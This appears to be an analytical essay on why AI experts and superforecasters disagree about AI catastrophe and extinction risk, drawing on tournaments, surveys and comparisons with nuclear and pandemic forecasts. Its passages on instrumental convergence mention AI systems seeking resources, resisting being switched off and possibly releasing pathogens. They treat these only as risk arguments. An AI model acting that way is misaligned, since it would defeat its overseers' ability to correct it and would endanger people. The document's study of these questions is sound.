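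The agreement over a thousand years is also weaker evidence than it looks, because hardly anyone has a worked-out view about the year 2800. People who are very unsure tend to choose moderate numbers, so two very unsure groups can easily give similar estimates. Still, the sceptics didn't regard AI as harmless, and several said even a 1% chance of extinction was far too high a risk to accept.

Economic growth is the clearest example of participants disagreeing about both what would happen and what it would mean. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the median sceptic gave 2%. Every concerned participant gave a higher probability than every sceptic. Ten of the 22 participants said such growth would make a catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely, and four said it would make no difference. Some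 would take it as a sign that AI had become dangerously powerful, and others as a sign that people had learned to control it. These interpretations didn't match the division between the two sides, since the ten who thought growth would raise the risk included five from each group.

### Theory, precedent and the burden of proof

Many of the arguments in the collaboration were about how to forecast in general. Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that humanity, after hundreds of thousands of years, would die out within decades. The concerned group found it more extraordinary to claim that humans would go on living safely beside something more intelligent than themselves, because the arrival of humans had wiped out large mammals on most continents.

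Teshi, a concerned participant, gave a good account of how the two sides reach such different numbers. Sceptics tend to list the steps needed for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while concerned people tend to do the same with the steps needed for humanity to survive. Suppose each list has five steps, and each step has a 50% chance given the ones before it. With the same evidence and correct arithmetic, the first method puts the risk of extinction at about 3% and the second puts it at about 97%.

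The two calculations can't both be right, and forecasting skill might help in choosing between them. A careful forecaster would check whether the steps are independent, since an AI that could defeat one safeguard might well defeat the next. They would also look for ways to reach the outcome that skip some steps.

The two groups also trusted different kinds of argument. The concerned group gave weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, such as the argument that an AI with almost any goal would want to gain resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics wanted to see such behaviour actually happen. Blake expected theories to fail in practice unless they were well grounded in something like mathematics, and Gus said he had discussed enough thought experiments at college to be highly sceptical of them. Wesley, in the concerned group, thought that comparisons with past cases are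 less useful for AI than for ordinary forecasts, so one has to argue about the details.

This looks like a lasting difference in outlook, which might come from education, forecasting practice or temperament. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's post thought the institute had no basis for calling the difference general. The concerned participants' trust in long theoretical arguments is part of their worldview, wise or not, if it extends to most subjects. If they trust such arguments only about AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to.

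Another commenter suggested that the preference for theory might follow from the position being defended. Nobody has ever built a machine more intelligent than people, and no technology has ever killed everyone. A sceptic can just point to that record, but someone who expects the future to break with the past has to explain why, which requires a theory with several steps. On this account, the sceptics would also rely on theory if they were defending a prediction of an unprecedented event, so we can infer little about why they hold their beliefs from how they argued in the collaboration.

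A third commenter accepted this explanation but didn't think it helped the concerned side. The commenter argued that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one hadn't persuaded intelligent people whom researchers had selected for their accuracy. The commenter also thought the concerned participants had more at stake personally, because if they are right, they are among the most important people in history, while a superforecaster loses little by going from 0.1% to 2%. The point about accuracy has some force, though it depends on how far accuracy on short-run questions carries over to this one. The point about stakes is weaker, because the organisers had recruited the sceptics for having defended low estimates well, and people find it hard to give up a position they are known for defending.

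Rosenberg and colleagues could not test any of these explanations, because they asked participants only about AI. The institute now wants to know whether the same difference appears in other debates, and whether it correlates with professional training, personality or accuracy. To help answer the first question, researchers could give Blake and Yael a long theoretical argument about another subject, such as an unprecedented financial collapse, and see whether Yael again finds it more convincing than Blake does.

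## What surveys show about knowledge and concern

Surveys cover far more AI experts than the collaboration, which had 22 participants. In one survey, the experts who knew least about AI safety research were also the least worried about catastrophe. If knowledge makes people worry, superforecasters who study the subject should move towards the experts' view. But worry could also lead people to study it, and a survey that questions each person only once can't show which came first.

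### The least familiar were the least concerned

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or at least a year of work in machine learning. Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% replied. Most of those emailed had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The others included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship during which Field ran the survey. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% on AI safety.

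Participants rated their knowledge of four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety, on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". One of the safety ideas was scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than people. Another was instrumental convergence, the name for the concerned side's argument in the collaboration that an AI with almost any goal would seek resources and avoid being switched off. Of Field's respondents, 63% had at most heard of the term. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well. (The abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all, which must be a slip.)

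Field measured concern by asking people how much they agreed with nine statements, such as that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are "generally overstated". People who knew more about instrumental convergence tended to agree less with that statement (correlation −0.23). Among people familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others.

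A correlation of −0.23 means familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers, and a handful of respondents may have produced most of that correlation. The published percentages and averages fit a sample of about 86 people who gave their occupation, only seven or eight of them safety researchers. When asked on a scale from 1 to 5 whether they agreed that the risks are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27, and people in industry 3.57. If the safety researchers also scored two points higher than everyone else on familiarity, where the standard deviation was 1.3, seven of them among 86 people would create a correlation of about −0.17 even if knowledge and concern were unrelated among the others. Calculating the correlation for academics alone would show how much of it remains.

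The questions also tested vocabulary more than understanding. About half the respondents thought sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control, but only 37% knew even a little about instrumental convergence. So at least one in seven accepted much of the idea without knowing the term.

### Does knowledge lead to concern?

Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. On this view, many machine-learning researchers have only encountered an oversimplified version of the argument, and would worry more if they read the original.

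Concern could just as easily lead to knowledge, since people who already fear AI have more reason to read about instrumental convergence. The economist Matt Clancy has similarly argued that pessimists are more likely to become experts on risk.

A third trait could drive both familiarity with safety research and concern about AI risk. Field cites a distinction by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt between an engineering approach to AI safety, which starts from the problems of existing systems, and a philosophical one, which uses thought experiments to reason about very advanced systems. People who enjoy abstract argument may both read more safety research and find it more convincing. The most concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine learning than the others, which fits this explanation. Friends and colleagues could have the same effect. For example, a fellowship in AI safety teaches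 people the field's terms and surrounds them with others who are worried about AI.

The survey can't separate the first two explanations, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 researchers answer, and 80 of the 200 who know a concept are worried, compared with 120 of the 800 who don't. These numbers could arise without anyone changing their mind, if 200 people were worried from the start and 40% of them looked the concept up, compared with 15% of the unworried. The same numbers would also result if 15% of everyone was worried at first, 200 people learned the concept in a compulsory course, and 50 of those 200 became worried as a result.

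Other kinds of data would differ depending on the explanation, as the table shows.

| Data | Learning raises concern | Concern leads to learning | A third trait drives both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lottery for places on a safety course | Winners become more worried than losers | Winners and losers stay equally worried | Winners and losers stay equally worried |
| Yearly surveys of the same people | Knowledge predicts later increases in concern | Concern predicts later increases in knowledge | Neither predicts changes in the other, once researchers account for the trait |
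| A comparison of people with the same trait | Better-informed people are more worried | Better-informed people are more worried | Knowledge and concern are unrelated |

More than one explanation may be true, which would produce mixed results. The lottery is the clearest test of the effect of learning, because it assigns people to the course at random. The comparison in the last row depends on researchers guessing the right trait and measuring it well.

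Field included a small experiment in which each participant read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but the increase could have been due to chance, and even very different texts had similar effects. This is weak evidence against the idea that learning raises concern. The reading took less than five minutes, and only 87 people continued past it, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

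The sceptics in the collaboration barely changed their forecasts after far more reading and discussion, but the organisers had chosen them because they defended low estimates. Other people might respond more to the same reading.

### Which AI experts?

The differences among Field's respondents show that the gap between experts and superforecasters depends on who counts as an AI expert. If every safety researcher gave catastrophe a 10% chance and every other machine-learning researcher gave it 1%, the median would be 1% in a sample with 45% safety researchers and 10% in a sample with 55%. The XPT's 32 AI experts included both kinds of researcher, so their 3% median for extinction partly reflects how many of each took part.

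Much larger surveys have recruited experts based on their publications. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 who had published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. Depending on the question's wording, between 37.8% and 51.4% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Most of these researchers don't study risk for a living, so high estimates aren't confined to safety specialists. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to outperform humans at every task 11 years earlier than the others did.

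The research organisation AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies (10%) and analysed 1,580 of them. The median author gave a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% in 2023. The mean was 18.3%.

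The doubling of the median exaggerates the change. People favour round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median can jump from one to the other when only a few answers change. AI Impacts combined three wordings of the question in the 2024 data and found that 51% of authors gave at least 10%, a bare majority and close to the top of the 2023 range.

The low response rate could matter more. The organisers of the 2023 survey found that most groups they could compare had responded at similar rates, but nobody knows how worried the people who didn't reply were. If authors who give the worst outcomes at least a 10% chance were twice as likely to reply as the rest, their true share would be about 34%, not 51%. Portfolio reports that the sample also probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the six venues.

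The 26-fold difference between the authors' 10% and the superforecasters' 0.38% is not a like-for-like comparison. The authors were asked about loss of power as well as extinction, with no deadline of 2100. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* shows how much the threshold for a catastrophe can matter. Its experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, but a million deaths or $100 billion in losses was enough to count as catastrophic.

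Questions that seem to mean the same thing can get very different answers. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked some authors when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could do so for every occupation. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. In the 2024 survey the years were 2042 and 2098, still 56 years apart. Answers also varied with the format of the question. Authors asked to name the year when the chance would reach 50% for tasks put it 17 years away, while the answers of those asked for probabilities in fixed years implied 34 years. In the XPT, AI experts and superforecasters differed by only 14 years about when advanced AI would arrive. Both groups answered the same question, so wording can't explain that difference, but differences in wording make comparisons between surveys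 unreliable.

### Agreement about capabilities

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) avoids this problem by asking experts and superforecasters the same questions. Its experts include computer scientists, economists, industry leaders and policy researchers. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reported few differences between the experts' and superforecasters' predictions, and no systematic differences between the professions. If professional training determined what people expect from AI, economists and computer scientists would probably disagree more than this, at least about progress.

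*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the two groups still largely agreed in a survey run from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Both gave a median 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a top-10% professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Assuming the panellists do agree, the median forecast for when they will do so was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

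These dates are forecasts of what panellists will say, not of when AI will meet the definition. A superforecaster might expect AI to meet it in 2040 and the panel to argue about it until 2047. The Forecasting Research Institute had confused the two before, and corrected its report after readers objected to a question in the first survey, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*. The average expert had predicted that 23% of panellists would say a rapid-progress scenario best described the state of AI, which the report had presented as a 23% chance of that scenario by 2030.

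A question about time horizons was closer to a direct measurement. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) explains that METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it would take a human expert. A model with an 80% time horizon of three hours completes software tasks of that length about 80% of the time. When the survey opened, the best horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. METR published a result of 3.1 hours on 8 May, while the survey was still open, so both groups probably underestimated progress. The median expert expected an eight-hour horizon in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2028.

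The groups also agreed about AI's importance. Panellists rated its likely impact by 2040 on Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, on which electricity is an 8, agriculture a 9 and the rise of humans a 10. On average, experts put the probabilities of levels 8, 9 and 10 at 35%, 24% and 11%, and superforecasters put them at 34%, 23% and 8.5%.

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) found similar agreement in a small pilot study. The median expert gave a 20.5% chance that AI progress would become three times as fast if AI outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. The median superforecaster gave 18%.

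### A smaller gap on risk

Experts and superforecasters on the panel agreed about capabilities but still disagreed about risk, though much less than in the XPT. The panel's next survey, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked about an AI-caused catastrophe, as the XPT defined it. Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg report gives the medians, which the table compares with those from the XPT.

| Catastrophe by | XPT experts, 2022 | XPT superforecasters, 2022 | Ratio | Panel experts, 2026 | Panel superforecasters, 2026 | Ratio |
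|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% | 35 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 3 |
| 2050 | 5% | 0.73% | 6.8 | 2% | 0.88% | 2.3 |
| 2100 | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 | 5% | 2.4% | 2.1 |

For 2100, the ratio fell almost entirely because the experts' median dropped from 12% to 5%. The panel's experts are different people from those in the XPT, which recruited partly through organisations that work on existential risk. The simplest explanation is therefore that the institute recruited from a less worried group of experts, though some experts may also have become less worried since 2022. Anyone explaining the gap between AI experts and superforecasters needs to specify whether they mean the sixfold gap or the twofold one.

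The superforecasters' figures are more surprising. Their estimate of catastrophe by 2100 hardly changed between the XPT and the panel, although they expected advanced AI in 2060 in the XPT and AGI, defined differently, in 2047 on the panel. In the survey after the XPT, superforecasters' median estimate of extinction rose more than fourfold when they assumed AGI by 2070. These results may not conflict, because the outcomes and participants differ. Perhaps the superforecasters also saw reassuring evidence that offset the earlier date, or perhaps people are bad at predicting how they would respond to news about AI.

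Different expectations about the speed of progress don't explain the twofold gap either. The panellists also estimated the risk of catastrophe assuming rapid progress, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert's estimate for 2100 under this assumption is 10%, compared with 2% if progress is slow. According to Insider.gr, assuming rapid progress roughly doubled both groups' estimates. That would put the superforecasters at around 5%, still half the experts' figure.

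Superforecasters gave a median probability of 70%, and experts 62%, that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Any catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity would also count as such an event, so the chance of a catastrophe by 2050, if at least one such event happens by then, can be estimated by dividing the median for a catastrophe by the median for such an event. The result is about 1.3% for superforecasters and 3.2% for experts. A ratio of medians is only a rough guide to what individuals believe, but these ratios suggest that the two groups disagree about whether harm would grow to that scale. Some forecasters wrote that smaller disasters would lead governments to impose protections before anything so deadly happened.

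Two groups may also share a median date for AGI while one gives a much higher chance of it arriving within five years, when safeguards would be least ready. Researchers could check whether the people who expect AGI soonest are also the most worried by comparing each person's whole range of dates with their own risk estimate.

### Asking the same people again

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that almost all its questions matched those in the 2016 and 2022 surveys of AI researchers. This makes the surveys a good record of opinion in the field, but they don't show whether individuals changed their minds. If the median risk estimate rises from 5% to 10%, the same researchers may have become more worried, or worried people may have entered the field or become more willing to reply.

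The institute surveyed the same people more than once, so changes in their answers can't be due to a change in the panel's membership. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both the first survey, in summer 2025, and the one in April and May 2026, the experts' mean expected impact for AI in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on Silver's scale. The superforecasters' mean rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between the two groups shrank by about half in nine months.

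These people did change their forecasts, but the two surveys don't show why. Both groups lived through the same months of AI news, though they may not have read the same things, and there was no comparison group that missed the news. Regular forecasting for the panel may also have changed how its members think. The 74% of participants who stayed within one point of their first answer may still have changed their minds meaningfully, since a shift of less than one point can be larger than the 0.36-point gap between the groups at the start.

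If the institute repeated the risk questions, it could check whether both groups had multiplied their odds by the same factor. A difference would mean that the groups had learned different things or interpreted the same news differently. If the institute also asked panellists each year what they knew about AI safety, it could check whether knowledge usually rises before or after concern.

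## Whether the gap appears on other subjects

AI experts may give high estimates of AI risk because they expect disasters in general. If so, they should also give higher estimates than superforecasters for risks that have nothing to do with AI, such as asteroids. If their worry comes from beliefs about AI in particular, their forecasts on unrelated subjects should look like everyone else's. A cross-domain test, which compares the same people's forecasts on several unrelated subjects, can therefore help explain the gap.

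If the questions have known answers, the comparison also tests general forecasting ability. Someone with that ability should be more accurate than others on every subject, including those they know little about, whereas someone who relies on knowledge should be better than average only in their own field.

Suppose experts think a nuclear catastrophe is twice as likely as superforecasters do, and an AI catastrophe six times as likely. If general pessimism explains the doubling, it would also explain a factor of two in the AI gap, leaving a factor of three to be explained by beliefs about AI itself. This calculation assumes that the experts have no special reason to fear nuclear war and don't expect AI to start one.

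### Nuclear weapons and pandemics

The table compares the median forecasts for 2100 of the XPT's specialists in each subject with those of its superforecasters. The nuclear figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* and the disease figures come from Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* The last row, which covers experts from every field, comes from the Institute's announcement of the results.

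| Cause | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Ratio | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 2 | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 3.8 | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.85 | 0.0018% | 0.01% | 5.6 |
| Any cause | 9% | 20% | 2.2 | 1% | 6% | 6 |

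For catastrophe, the groups disagree most about AI. The ratio of the experts' forecast to the superforecasters' is 2.8 times as large for AI as for nuclear weapons, 1.5 times as large as for engineered pathogens, and 6.6 times as large as for natural pathogens. For extinction, the ratio for AI is only 6% larger than the ratio for nuclear weapons, and much smaller than the ratio for engineered pathogens.

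Dividing each group's extinction median by its catastrophe median gives a rough estimate of how likely the group thinks a catastrophe is to kill nearly everyone. For AI, the result is 25% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters, so they disagree mainly about whether there will be a catastrophe. For nuclear weapons, it is 6.9% for the experts and 1.9% for the superforecasters, and for engineered pathogens, it is 33% and 1.3%. On those subjects, the groups disagree more about whether humanity would survive a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the nuclear gap may come from different views about nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause. The nuclear experts gave a 4.5% chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by 2030, and the superforecasters gave 4%, though only four nuclear experts answered.

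The ratio of 100 for engineered pathogens is very uncertain. The institute asked about catastrophe and extinction from pathogens only in surveys before and after the tournament, because it worried that written arguments might help someone build a weapon. Williams reports that 14 biorisk experts answered the first survey and seven answered the second, which supplied the figures in the table. With seven independent answers, a 98% confidence interval for the median runs from the lowest answer to the highest. The superforecasters' median for extinction from engineered pathogens fell about tenfold between the surveys, while the experts' rose slightly, possibly only because half of them had dropped out.

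The superforecasters were more pessimistic than the experts on some questions. They gave a slightly higher chance of catastrophe from a natural pathogen, and predicted more nuclear warheads and more nuclear-armed countries. They also expected 0.68 deadly laboratory leaks by 2050, compared with the biorisk experts' 0.5. The biorisk experts expected more biological attacks that kill at least 1,000 people (3.4 by 2050, compared with the superforecasters' 2), but their median forecast for attacks that kill 100,000 was zero. That forecast is hard to reconcile with the 1% chance they gave of extinction from an engineered virus by 2100. Williams suggests that the experts may not have connected their forecasts, or may have had other routes to extinction in mind, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen.

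Each row of the table also covers different experts, so the table can't show how the same people forecast across subjects. Nuclear specialists could have their own reasons to worry about nuclear war, just as AI specialists could about AI. Forecasts by experts outside their own field are more useful here. The 45 XPT experts who worked on neither nuclear weapons nor existential risk in general gave an 8% chance of nuclear catastrophe by 2100, the same as the nuclear experts. Their median for nuclear extinction was 0.19%, roughly halfway between the superforecasters' 0.074% and the nuclear experts' 0.55% on a logarithmic scale. Compared with superforecasters, experts on AI, biology and climate therefore shared all of the nuclear experts' extra concern about catastrophe and about half of their extra concern about extinction.

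This is the best evidence in the XPT that experts and superforecasters differ in some general way. The experts may be more pessimistic, but they might also have trusted other experts more than the superforecasters did, since these forecasts were made after the teams had read each other's arguments. The superforecasters may also be the unusual group. In a parallel survey of 478 college graduates, the median respondent gave nuclear catastrophe a 10% chance and nuclear extinction 2%, more than any group in the tournament.

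A later study suggests that the nuclear ratio depends a lot on the participants and the wording of the question. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the study with the Open Nuclear Network, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear risk. Pax Sapiens' *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* summarises it. Experts put the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045 at 5%, and superforecasters put it at 1%. That ratio of 5 is close to the XPT's ratio for AI catastrophe. The XPT's superforecasters had given a 1.83% chance that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, by 2050. The later study's superforecasters thus gave a lower probability even though the death toll in their question was much smaller and the deadline only five years earlier. If two sets of superforecasters can differ this much about nuclear war,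 we shouldn't read much into the difference between a ratio of 2 for one subject and 5.6 for another.

### The correlation with asteroids

People who worry about AI also tend to worry about other risks. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, treats this as a reason to trust the superforecasters. Clancy asks whether faster science does more good than harm, and his answer depends on whose forecasts of engineered pandemics he uses. He gives about a three in four chance that the superforecasters are right rather than the experts.

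To see whether the participants most worried about AI were pessimistic in general, he looked at a question that AI should hardly affect. The XPT had asked for the chance that, by 2100, natural events such as asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes or solar flares would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The question excluded natural diseases, as *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* notes. The third of participants most worried about AI gave a 0.14% chance, and the least worried third gave 0.01%, a fourteenfold difference.

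Clancy concludes that either the experts are too pessimistic in general or the superforecasters are too optimistic. He thinks the first is more likely, because gloomy people have a reason to study catastrophes, but he sees no reason why excessively optimistic people would join forecasting tournaments and win them. Superforecasters also lose points when their optimism proves wrong, while experts may never find out that they were too pessimistic.

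This argument is incomplete because Clancy sorted people by how much they worried about AI, not by whether they were experts or superforecasters. If pessimists had gone into risk research, the experts as a group should have given much higher forecasts than the superforecasters for asteroids and volcanoes. But the two groups nearly agreed about extinction from natural causes. Both findings can be true if each group contains similar proportions of pessimists and optimists. General pessimism would then explain why some superforecasters are more worried than others, but not why the AI experts' median is so much higher than the superforecasters'. The evidence on nuclear forecasts by outside experts supports the opposite conclusion, so the question is still open.

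If pessimists do choose to study catastrophes, experts' forecasts will be higher than those of the population they came from, but not necessarily too high. Suppose equal numbers of people think a risk is 1%, 3% and 9%, and only the last group studies it. The specialists' median will be three times the whole population's, which is too high if the true risk is 3% but correct if it is 9%.

Clancy also cites the finding that people who predicted others' forecasts well gave lower estimates of risk. The best-scoring fifth of superforecasters put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, while the worst-scoring fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. But Clancy wrote before the institute scored the 38 questions that have now resolved. Those scores showed no clear relationship between accuracy and estimates of long-run risk.

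### Other reasons for the correlation

Karger suggested to Rodriguez and Harris that the worriers may think society is fragile or that regulators generally respond badly. Even the death toll from an asteroid impact depends on how fragile society is. A large impact, a supervolcano and a nuclear war could all ruin harvests by blocking sunlight. Someone who expects the food trade to collapse in such conditions should give higher forecasts for all three, and could be right. Their forecasts would be correlated because all three risks threaten the food supply, not because of bias.

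Natural pandemics don't fit this explanation as well. The biorisk experts gave a median chance of 8.14% that a natural pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within five years, and 0.85% that one would kill more than 10%. These forecasts imply that about one in ten of the smaller disasters would become the larger kind. The superforecasters' medians of 3.63% and 1% imply more than one in four. If anything, the experts seem to think society is less fragile here than the superforecasters do, though fewer of the experts answered the second question.

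Part of the correlation could also come from how people use very small numbers. Two people may both feel that a disaster is "extremely unlikely", but one writes 0.1% and the other writes 0.001%. If each does the same on every question, forecasts on different questions will be correlated even if the two people agree about all the risks. Superforecasters gave 25 of the 31 forecasts of exactly zero across four extinction questions, although they made up only about half of the participants, according to figures in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*.

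A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose the experts and superforecasters have the same beliefs, but the experts write down less extreme numbers:

expert's forecast = (superforecaster's forecast)^0.72

The exponent turns the superforecasters' 0.074% for nuclear extinction by 2100 into roughly the nuclear experts' 0.55%. The same formula predicts that the nuclear experts would give 0.025% for 2030 and 0.13% for 2050, and they gave 0.02% and 0.12%. For AI by 2100, it predicts 6.3% for catastrophe and 1.8% for extinction, while the AI experts gave 12% and 3%. A difference in how people write small probabilities could therefore produce a large part of the AI gap, but the AI experts' forecasts are still almost twice as high as the formula predicts. The formula fails badly for natural pandemics, where it predicts that the experts would give catastrophe a 3.6% chance and they gave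 0.85%, so response style alone can't explain all the forecasts.

AI could also cause some of the other disasters, so anyone who worries about AI has a reason to worry about those too. Hadshar reports that XPT teams described AI systems killing people with engineered pathogens or nuclear weapons. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters for the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, but said it would be 1.5% if AI models reached certain levels of performance, such as matching teams of experts at solving problems in virology experiments.

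Suppose two people accept both of these figures, but one puts the chance of such AI at 80% and the other at 10%. Their overall forecasts will be 1.26% and 0.42%, a threefold difference, even though they agree completely about biology. The total risk of extinction is an even worse comparison, because the AI experts' 3% for AI is half of the 6% that experts as a whole gave for all causes. Clancy's asteroid example avoids this problem, so it is a better test than nuclear war or engineered pathogens.

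The way superforecasters are selected could also contribute to the gap. A few calm years can reward people who give too little weight to rare upheavals, although Clancy doubts that tournaments favour excessive optimists. His point about feedback doesn't help much with rare disasters, because errors about them barely affect tournament scores.

The superforecasters were more optimistic than the biorisk experts about natural pandemics. Williams reports that several XPT teams estimated from history a 20% to 24% chance that a pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The biorisk experts' forecast of 8.14% implies that modern medicine and other changes have reduced this risk by about 60%, while the superforecasters' 3.63% implies a reduction of more than 80%. The superforecasters therefore moved further from the historical base rate than the experts did, so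 they weren't just applying a cautious rule about base rates. They may have been right, since vaccines and antibiotics have improved enormously.

### Does forecasting skill carry over?

Superforecasters beat the experts on the XPT's scored questions about climate technology but not on those about AI benchmarks. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the Good Judgment Project showed ordinary people could match or perhaps beat experts in "some domains", a more limited claim than the word "superforecaster" suggests.

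Clancy found two relevant older comparisons. In one, a 2023 study by Rhys, academics and superforecasters were rewarded for accurately predicting the effects of economic development programmes two to nine years later. Their single best guesses were about equally accurate, but the superforecasters' ranges contained the answer more often. This suggests that the skill that carries over best is knowing how unsure to be. That skill would help in forecasting extreme outcomes, but the finding doesn't show in which direction the experts are wrong about extinction, because experts whose ranges are too narrow would give extreme outcomes too little probability rather than too much.

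The other comparison, a 2014 report by Gary Ackerman, covers biological attacks. Futurists and biosecurity experts estimated the chance that various groups would carry out an attack between 2013 and 2022, giving a low, middle and high figure for each. The low figures add up to 1.23 expected attacks, the middle figures to 2.75 and the high figures to 5.4. Apparently one attack occurred. Clancy takes this as slight support for the superforecasters, because their median on biological risk in the XPT was similar to the lower end of the experts' range.

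This support is weak. If attacks happen independently, exactly one attack is about twice as likely when the expected number is 1.23 as when it is 2.75, so the result favours the low figures over the middle ones by about 2 to 1. Even if the middle figures were right, one attack or none would occur about a quarter of the time. The study also included no superforecasters, and it was about attacks by particular groups, not pandemics that kill a tenth of humanity.

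In the Forecasting Research Institute's later biosecurity study, both experts and superforecasters expected the AI capabilities in question to arrive in 2030 at the earliest. The institute reports that research with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that some of these capabilities already existed. The experts' knowledge of biology didn't help them much with a question about AI progress, and neither did the superforecasters' general skill. This is only one surprise, though, and it probably overlaps with those about AI benchmarks in the XPT.

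Some people forecast well from one contest to the next. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement listed forecasters whom Scott Alexander had singled out in his 2023 competition, most of them for doing well two years running. The list included the Samotsvety team, the combined forecasts on Metaculus and possibly a forecaster called Peter Wildeford. The commenter believed that all of them gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. This agrees with the earlier evidence on Samotsvety, though the commenter admitted that the sample is tiny and that people who think AI is dangerous are more likely to notice the pattern.

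Noise makes it hard to measure how well skill carries over. If everyone answers questions on two subjects, the correlation between their scores will be

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability on first subject × reliability on second)

Suppose, as before, that 38 questions measure skill with a reliability of 0.4. A set of 20 questions would then have a reliability of about 0.26, so even if skill carried over perfectly from AI to disease, people's scores on 20 questions about each would have a correlation of only about 0.26. With 100 questions on each subject, the correlation would be about 0.64. A weak correlation in a tournament with few questions is therefore poor evidence that skill is specific to one subject.

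The Forecasting Research Institute's short proficiency test could help, because researchers can give it to busy experts who would not spend months in a tournament. To separate aptitude from beliefs about AI, the test should contain no questions about AI. If it measures a general ability, people with high scores should later forecast AI, war and disease more accurately, even on subjects they have never studied.

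### What a good test would need

A better cross-domain test would ask the same people about many subjects, with questions that resolve within a few years. In the XPT, each person answered only some of the shorter-run questions, and the scored results the institute highlighted mostly showed fast progress in AI and slow progress in climate technology. An expert who understands AI and an expert who always expects rapid change would both have done well on the AI questions.

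To tell them apart more clearly, researchers should include AI questions where change turned out to be slow and questions on other subjects where it was fast. Suppose each question asks whether something will change faster than its past trend, and forecasters give a 70% probability to the answer they expect, or 50% if they have no expectation. The table shows their Brier scores (lower is better).

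| Forecaster | AI, fast change | AI, slow change | Other subjects, fast change | Other subjects, slow change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always expects fast change | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| Always expects slow change | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.18 |
| Understands only AI | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Forecasts well on every subject | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

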